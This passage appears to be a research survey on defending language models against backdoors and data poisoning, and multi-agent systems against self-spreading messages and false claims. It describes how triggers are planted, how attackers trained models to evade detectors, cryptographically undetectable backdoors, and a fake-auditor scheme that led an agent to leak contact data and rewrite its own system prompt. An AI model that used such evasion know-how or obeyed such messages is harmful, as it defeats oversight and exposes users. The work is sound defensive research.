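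The method needs the model's weights, but no training data, clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The last step also needs a way to measure the change in behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws, but a defender would only think to use one if they were already worried about insecure code.

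A defender can sometimes activate a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, single tokens from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. But an attacker could prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

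In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that used gradients to improve a string step by step never found the planted trigger, and instead produced strings that broke the model's safety training in general.

Trying tokens one at a time did better. The researchers tested about 24,000 tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million answers per model. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had deliberately included the trigger among the tokens they tested, and the method requires far more computation if the trigger has several tokens. It also fails when almost any token has the same effect as the trigger. In one safety classifier, 97%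 of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe.

Some triggers are topics instead of fixed strings. Hughes and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor triggered by phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it in up to 97% of cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find this kind of trigger by starting from a known behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

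### Probing internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum:

score = w · h

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and w is a list of weights. A developer can calculate w the same way as a steering vector, by averaging the difference in activations between paired texts, such as honest and deceptive answers. A high score on a new input suggests that the model's internal state resembles the deceptive examples.

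*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% even when the pairs contained no information about the trigger. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen normal one.

Probes need access to the activations while the model runs, and they give no warning until a triggered input arrives, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking that it is safe beforehand. False alarms are also a problem because triggers are rare in practice. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a probe catches 99% of triggered inputs but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 1% of its alarms are real.

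A probe for the planted behaviour can also miss the signal that leads to it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model in which nine Latin tokens cause a switch from English to French. A probe for the text's language still classified the triggered state as English through the middle and late layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in a similar setting, but the researchers had examples of triggered prompts to learn from.

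### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to find exactly what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this change to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is nearly useless on its own, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produced similar token rankings, with a correlation of 0.78.

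Khilar therefore compares each token's value, a, with its values in about five clean fine-tunes:

z = (a − average in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The method calculates a z score for each token, which is the number of standard deviations its value lies above the average in clean models. A token with a value of 3 has a z of 10 if clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while a token with a value of 10 is unremarkable if clean models also average 10. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

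An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. When Khilar added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The main tests also used a synthetic task and models with well under a billion parameters.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations instead of weights, and don't need the suspect's original model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The score for a new prompt x is the total gap between the two models across all layers:

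s(x) = ‖r₁(x) − h₁(x)‖ + ‖r₂(x) − h₂(x)‖ + …

Here r₁ and h₁ are the first-layer activations of the reference and the suspect. One suspect model answered obsessive Harry Potter fans with quotations from the villain, Voldemort. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, the prompts that triggered these quotations scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored 3.7 above. Prompts close to the trigger can therefore help a defender find it.

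The method works only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of prompts and specified a few of the related groups by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a random string. However, the method doesn't rely on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation when they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own. They also trained models to evade their detector, but could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

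Both comparisons need a clean reference model. If the poison entered during pretraining, the original model already contains it, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would cancel out its effect on the weights.

### Auditing by questioning

Questioning a model only requires sending it prompts, so it also works on models that a company keeps on its own servers. Draganov and colleagues used it to audit models poisoned with Phantom Transfer, their attack that hides a preference in innocuous answers. They asked each model four questions, including "What's your favorite thing?", and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers suggested tampering. The simple version of the attack made models promote Ronald Reagan, and the backdoored version made them promote Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan.

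| Model | Flagged, simple version | Flagged, backdoored version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma 3, for comparison | 30% | 10% |

The audit revealed less than the 100% figures suggest. The judge mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma 3 and none for the other two models. With the backdoored version, the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism and never identified the attack as a backdoor, even in Gemma 3. The only clean model in the comparison was a Gemma, so the results don't show how often the judge would flag a clean GPT-4.1 or OLMo.

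The researchers also wrote the beginning of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model complete it. This requires control over the model's output, so they could test only Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The judge flagged 60% of evaluations for the simple version of Gemma 3 and 100% for that of OLMo 2. For the backdoored versions, it flagged 50% and 10%, compared with 40% for the clean model.

Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions another at length, barely distinguished poisoned models from a clean one. Under the default instructions, the poisoned models, with or without a backdoor, scored 6.2 to 7.8 on its ten-point scale for behaviour that needs attention, and the clean model scored 6.4. Instructing the auditor to look for favouritism or conditional behaviour helped little.

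None of the four direct questions mentioned Reagan, so none contained the backdoor's trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to identify and output its own trigger. This requires permission to train the model as well as question it.

### Removal by pruning and targeted retraining

Finding the trace of a backdoor doesn't necessarily reveal which weights to change. When Khilar restored every weight the scan had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* similarly found that internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response.

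Pruning deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than ordinary skills do. Hughes and colleagues tested this on backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, cut the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made answers hostile in tone, pruning half of the components cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the knowledge score also fell, from 58% to 44%. Such losses would make the repaired model hard to use.

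A developer who has found the exact trigger can retrain the model directly against it. Retraining against an approximate trigger is riskier, because the model can learn to respond only to the exact one. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 study of backdoors and safety training, training against inputs that brought out the bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

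Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a trigger by working on the activations. It has two alternating steps:

1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes the model misbehave.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model behaves well despite δ.

If some δ resembles the effect of the real trigger, the second step should weaken the backdoor too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted form of the method, which aims at a particular bad behaviour, improved backdoor removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger. The defender still has to think of the behaviour in order to target it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) instead describes removing unknown backdoors through the internal mechanisms they share with a dummy backdoor.

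### Unlearning poisoned examples

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model equivalent to one that never saw certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. It was developed largely for privacy, to handle requests from people who want a company to delete known records. In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods failed to undo data poisoning.

The developer often knows only some of the poisoned examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out that even full retraining then fails, because the unidentified examples plant the trigger again. If 500 poisoned documents entered a pretraining collection and the developer found half of them, the remaining 250 would match the number that was enough to plant a trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

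Schoepf and Foster designed a method for this case that changes the trained model's weights directly. It removed poison more effectively than the earlier method it builds on and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Results since then have been mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on image classifiers under the favourable assumption that the owner had identified the poison, but success still varied greatly with the type of attack. When the number of mislabelled pictures to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer preserved the model's accuracy.

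*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether unlearning in language models can extend to triggers the defender has never identified. If it can, that would address the main weakness of the earlier methods, which need at least some of the poison to start.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tools may not be enough against an attacker who controls the whole training process. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The paper gives two kinds of construction, each of which hides the backdoor from a different type of auditor.

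The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The seller adds a hidden check on the least important digits of each application:

new model(x) = the seller's chosen answer, if the digits in x contain a valid signature; otherwise the original model(x)

Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. This method works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from an auditor limited to sending inputs and observing outputs. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

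The second kind stays hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks that pass their input through a layer of randomly chosen weights and train only the part after that layer. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training program, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Telling these from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If someone found a fast way to solve it, the attack would no longer be guaranteed to stay hidden.

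According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), this second proof covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which excludes today's language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deep networks. The clean and backdoored versions are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would not reliably distinguish them. Here too, the attacker trains the model.

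These proofs do not apply to someone who only adds documents to a training set, because that person controls neither the weights nor the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable because of spectral signatures. That argument looks weaker now that spectral signatures have failed against Phantom Transfer.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* makes the stronger argument that an attacker who controls only the training data cannot plant a backdoor whose triggers follow a rule too hard to learn. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and uses it to label a set of training examples. If a model trained on those examples applies the rule correctly to new inputs, it has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a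 working copy of the rule.

The paper tests this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Four language models learned to apply the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders' models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. The hard rule multiplied every number by its own secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attackers' and defenders' models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

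The proof does not cover attackers who also tailor the training inputs to a secret key. It is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not deciding whether a model has a backdoor. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and obtaining those is the hardest part of most audits.

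## Defences between communicating agents

An agent with clean weights can still pick up a harmful instruction or a false claim from another agent. Defences against this kind of spread act on the text that agents exchange and store, and their results vary widely. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' system prompts, self-copying messages almost stopped spreading. When Yu and colleagues reminded agents to judge evidence for themselves, acceptance of invented claims fell only from 84.4% to 79.7%. The experiments used different models and measures, but there is good reason to expect such a gap.

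### Form and content

Papadopoulos and colleagues warned agents that a request to do something and pass it on is a "mind virus", and asked them to refuse it and help stop the spread. An agent can recognise such a request from the message alone, without knowing who wrote the message or whether it is true. The attacker can't easily leave out the request to pass the message on, because agents soon stop spreading a message that doesn't clearly ask them to.

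When a false claim is plausible, nothing in its form marks it as false. "Xiaomi sells a tracker called the Smart Band 7" is true, but replacing "7" with "Rowan" makes it false. A rule that checks only form must accept both versions or reject both, so an agent needs information from outside the message to tell them apart.

The warning also held up against an adaptive attacker, a test that most of the other defences below have not faced. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated their evolutionary search against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that carried the warning. The model rewriting the messages could read the failed conversations to see what it had to overcome. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, none had spread beyond one hop. One message, which disguised the copying as a maintenance tip for agents that lose their context, infected about 5% of the agents it reached. At that rate, each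 infected agent would have to meet more than 20 others for the number of infections to grow. In rare cases a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the message on, so the warning protects the group better than it protects the first reader.

The search covered one model, and the researchers did not supply known jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its rules. They expect small changes to the warning would defeat a more sophisticated message. But a defender can make those changes only after noticing the attack.

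### False memories as a vaccine

Caution makes agents less useful if they also refuse harmless requests. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both how well defences stopped attacks and whether agents still accepted harmless requests. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a message meant to make the team cause an explosion. They used 12 such messages and tested each defence in 36 simulations on each of five OpenAI models.

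Two of the defences were general safety instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to counteract the spread. The other two were "vaccines", which gave each agent a false first memory of safely handling a malicious request unrelated to explosions. In one such memory, someone asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address. In the passive vaccine the agent refused, and in the active one it also alerted its colleagues.

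To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often they complied.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

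Each row covers 180 simulations, so the active vaccine cut the number of explosions from 42 to 18. According to the paper's summary, the defences tend to reduce cooperation, but on average only the instructions did. A likely reason is that a general instruction to be suspicious applies to anything unusual, while a remembered example applies mainly to requests that resemble it.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which avoided an explosion half the time with or without it. Both kinds of instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of harmless requests without a defence but only 16.7% under active instructions. The study also fixed its attack messages in advance, so it does not show how a vaccine would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

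The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues used describes a narrower pattern than "suspicious messages", so it may reduce cooperation less. It could still make agents reject a legitimate notice that they ought to forward, such as a product recall.

### Corrections depend on knowing what is false

Yu and colleagues compared their reminder with three other measures. In all of these runs, the fabricator stopped posting before round 5. The reminder and the source labels were in place from the start, and the corrections arrived after round 5.

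| Measure | Honest agents accepting the claim | Claims accepted by all five honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Labels on official sources | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refutation article | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels marked the real web pages in the search results as official, but none of those pages mentioned the invented items, so the pages neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

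The refutation was a single article disputing the claim, and it competed with up to 30 supporting articles for a place in the search results. The correction was a platform notice stating that a review had found the claim false. It was placed among every agent's incoming messages, so it reached them regardless of the search results. Direct delivery probably explains much of the correction's advantage, but the notice also carried the platform's authority, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

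Both corrections require someone to know which claim is false. Xiaomi could confirm that it never made the Rowan, but refuting a false claim about a company's internal rules might require an employee. A correction also comes too late for an agent that has already bought the product.

An attacker could imitate an official correction. Xie and colleagues found that false claims presented as company policy usually made it into a team's final product, so a forged fact-check might turn agents against a true claim. Yu and colleagues did not test this, and their fabricator had stopped communicating before any correction appeared.

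### Tags and provenance labels

In message tagging, the software labels each incoming message with its sender so that the model can give it less authority than a message from the user. The tag adds only a few words, but a model can read it and still obey the message. In the chains run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, every incoming message already named the agent that sent it, yet messages saved in SOUL.md still infected 55% of new agents. The search had selected those messages with the tags in place, so they were in effect adapted to this simple kind of tag.

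The model's understanding of the sender seems to matter more. When the researchers told agents that their contacts came from a social network, infection rates dropped substantially. A tag describing the sender as an unknown outsider might have a similar effect, but it could also make agents ignore useful colleagues.

A provenance label records where a claim originally came from, as well as who sent the latest message. With such labels, an agent that heard the same claim from three other agents could see that all three relied on one article, and count them as a single source.

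Rewording a message can break the link to its source, as it did when an agent in a Microsoft Research test turned an attacker's request into a friendly questionnaire. The software therefore has to record each message's source, because an agent may leave it out when rewriting the message.

False identities are a harder problem. In another test on the same platform, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names and had each contact an agent about an invented audit. Each account named the other two as auditors who could confirm the story. One agent received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five contacts and summaries of their conversations. Some agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential." Accurate sender labels would only have shown three different accounts. Consulting other agents is also risky in this situation,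 yet in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, one agent that a warned agent had cured wrote itself a rule to do so when unsure.

Microsoft Research recommends provenance logs, checks that sources are independent, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, and limits on hops and message rates. It reports no tests of these measures. In principle, if each agent contacts two others and each contact has a 55% chance of infection, a limit of five hops would hold the expected total to about 6.7 newly affected agents. The limit fails if the software restarts the count when an agent rewrites the message.

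### A record of each claim's ancestry

Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between agents and keeps a record of every claim they exchange, including its source and the claims that support or contradict it. It handles each message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from them, blocks claims that contradict them and marks the rest as uncertain.
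3. It either forwards the uncertain claims with a tag or checks them against a knowledge base, depending on the mode.
4. If it has blocked a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the contradicted claims and sends the rest.

The researchers tested the program on three frameworks with three ways of presenting a false claim. The lightest mode checks no uncertain claims, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strict mode checks them all. The table compares these modes with agents reviewing their own messages and with AGrail, a guard that screens whole messages. It gives the average tokens and time per usable, uninfected product.

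| Defence | Final product not infected | Usable and not infected | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Record, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Record, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Record, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

AGrail often kept the false claim out of the final product, but the team then rarely finished its work. Removing individual claims let the rest of each message through.

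Xie and colleagues report that their defence prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for the mode that does the least checking, and some individual results were lower. In the LangGraph framework, this mode prevented infection in only 58.3% of runs when the claim looked like company policy. When the claim looked like an urgent security measure, all three modes prevented infection in 76.7% of runs, so extra checking did not help.

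Detecting false claims did almost nothing to prevent infection unless the program also blocked them. When it screened claims without blocking them, 3.1% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2.2% without any defence, although the screening used nearly five times as many tokens. Similarly, Vaid's agents copied rejected cheats that stayed in the shared record.

The program still needs a trusted source of facts. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, and a real one would have gaps. A claim about an unknown wristband neither follows from confirmed facts nor contradicts them, so the mode that uses the least compute would forward it as uncertain. A false claim that the program confirmed by mistake could do more damage, because the program would then pass later claims that followed from it. An attacker who understood the system might try to cause this, but Xie and colleagues excluded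 adaptive attackers from their study.

### Restricting what agents write to memory

Most infected agents in the chain experiments saved the message in SOUL.md, which is part of their system prompt. If agents could not edit that file, the message would have to persist in ordinary files, where its infection rate was 17%. An infected agent would then have to meet about six others, instead of two, for the message to keep spreading.

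The rate could be higher if agents that would have chosen SOUL.md had to use ordinary files, and an attacker could also search for messages that work well from those files. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test a read-only SOUL.md.

A read-only file also blocks useful changes. Cured agents wrote warnings into SOUL.md, and an agent may have good reasons to record what it has learned about its job. Developers could require a person to approve each change, but this takes time and fails if the person approves changes without reading them. A read-only restriction would have stopped one agent on Microsoft's platform, which ran a function that added the fake auditors' text to its own system prompt.

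Limits on memory protect much less against ordinary false claims. A note that the Rowan is a good tracker looks like any other product note. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, agents with search but no memory accepted about as many claims as agents with both.

Cleaning up after an outbreak is also difficult. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once a message has infected a large part of a network, defenders would have to reset most of the infected agents at the same time, because agents that are still infected could reinfect the others.

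### Auditable belief updates

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents store their beliefs in an explicit form that people and programs can inspect. Each entry records a belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and a score for its vulnerability to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" rejects large changes that rest on little evidence and exploit a vulnerable belief.

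The proposal also limits the influence of group agreement. In simplified form,

new belief = update from the incoming message + γ × λ × pull of the group's view

Here λ sets the strength of social influence and γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of γ falls when the agreeing agents share a source, offer little evidence, appear to coordinate or all belong to one cluster. If the group would otherwise raise an agent's belief in the wristband by 0.30, a γ of 0.2 reduces the rise to 0.06. Estimating γ is difficult because the three fake auditors varied their wording and timing to look independent.

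The evidence so far is preliminary. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the firewall reduced manipulation, but the results depend on the rules they chose for how beliefs change. They also tested a prototype on 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images. It reduced unsafe responses from 67.92% to 8.19% and wrongly blocked 1.00% of harmless cases. In 400 cases involving attacks on tools and memory, agents chose the attacker's tool 6.50% of the time without the firewall and never with it. These tests measured individual agents' responses and tool choices, so they give little direct evidence about how a claim spreads through a group. They also used fixed cases rather than an attacker who adapts to the defence.

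Errors can also build up in an explicit record of beliefs. Li and colleagues warn that automated detectors can wrongly block people who write in certain dialects. If the system also models its users, it may record which of their beliefs are easiest to change. That information threatens the users' privacy and would help anyone who wanted to manipulate them.
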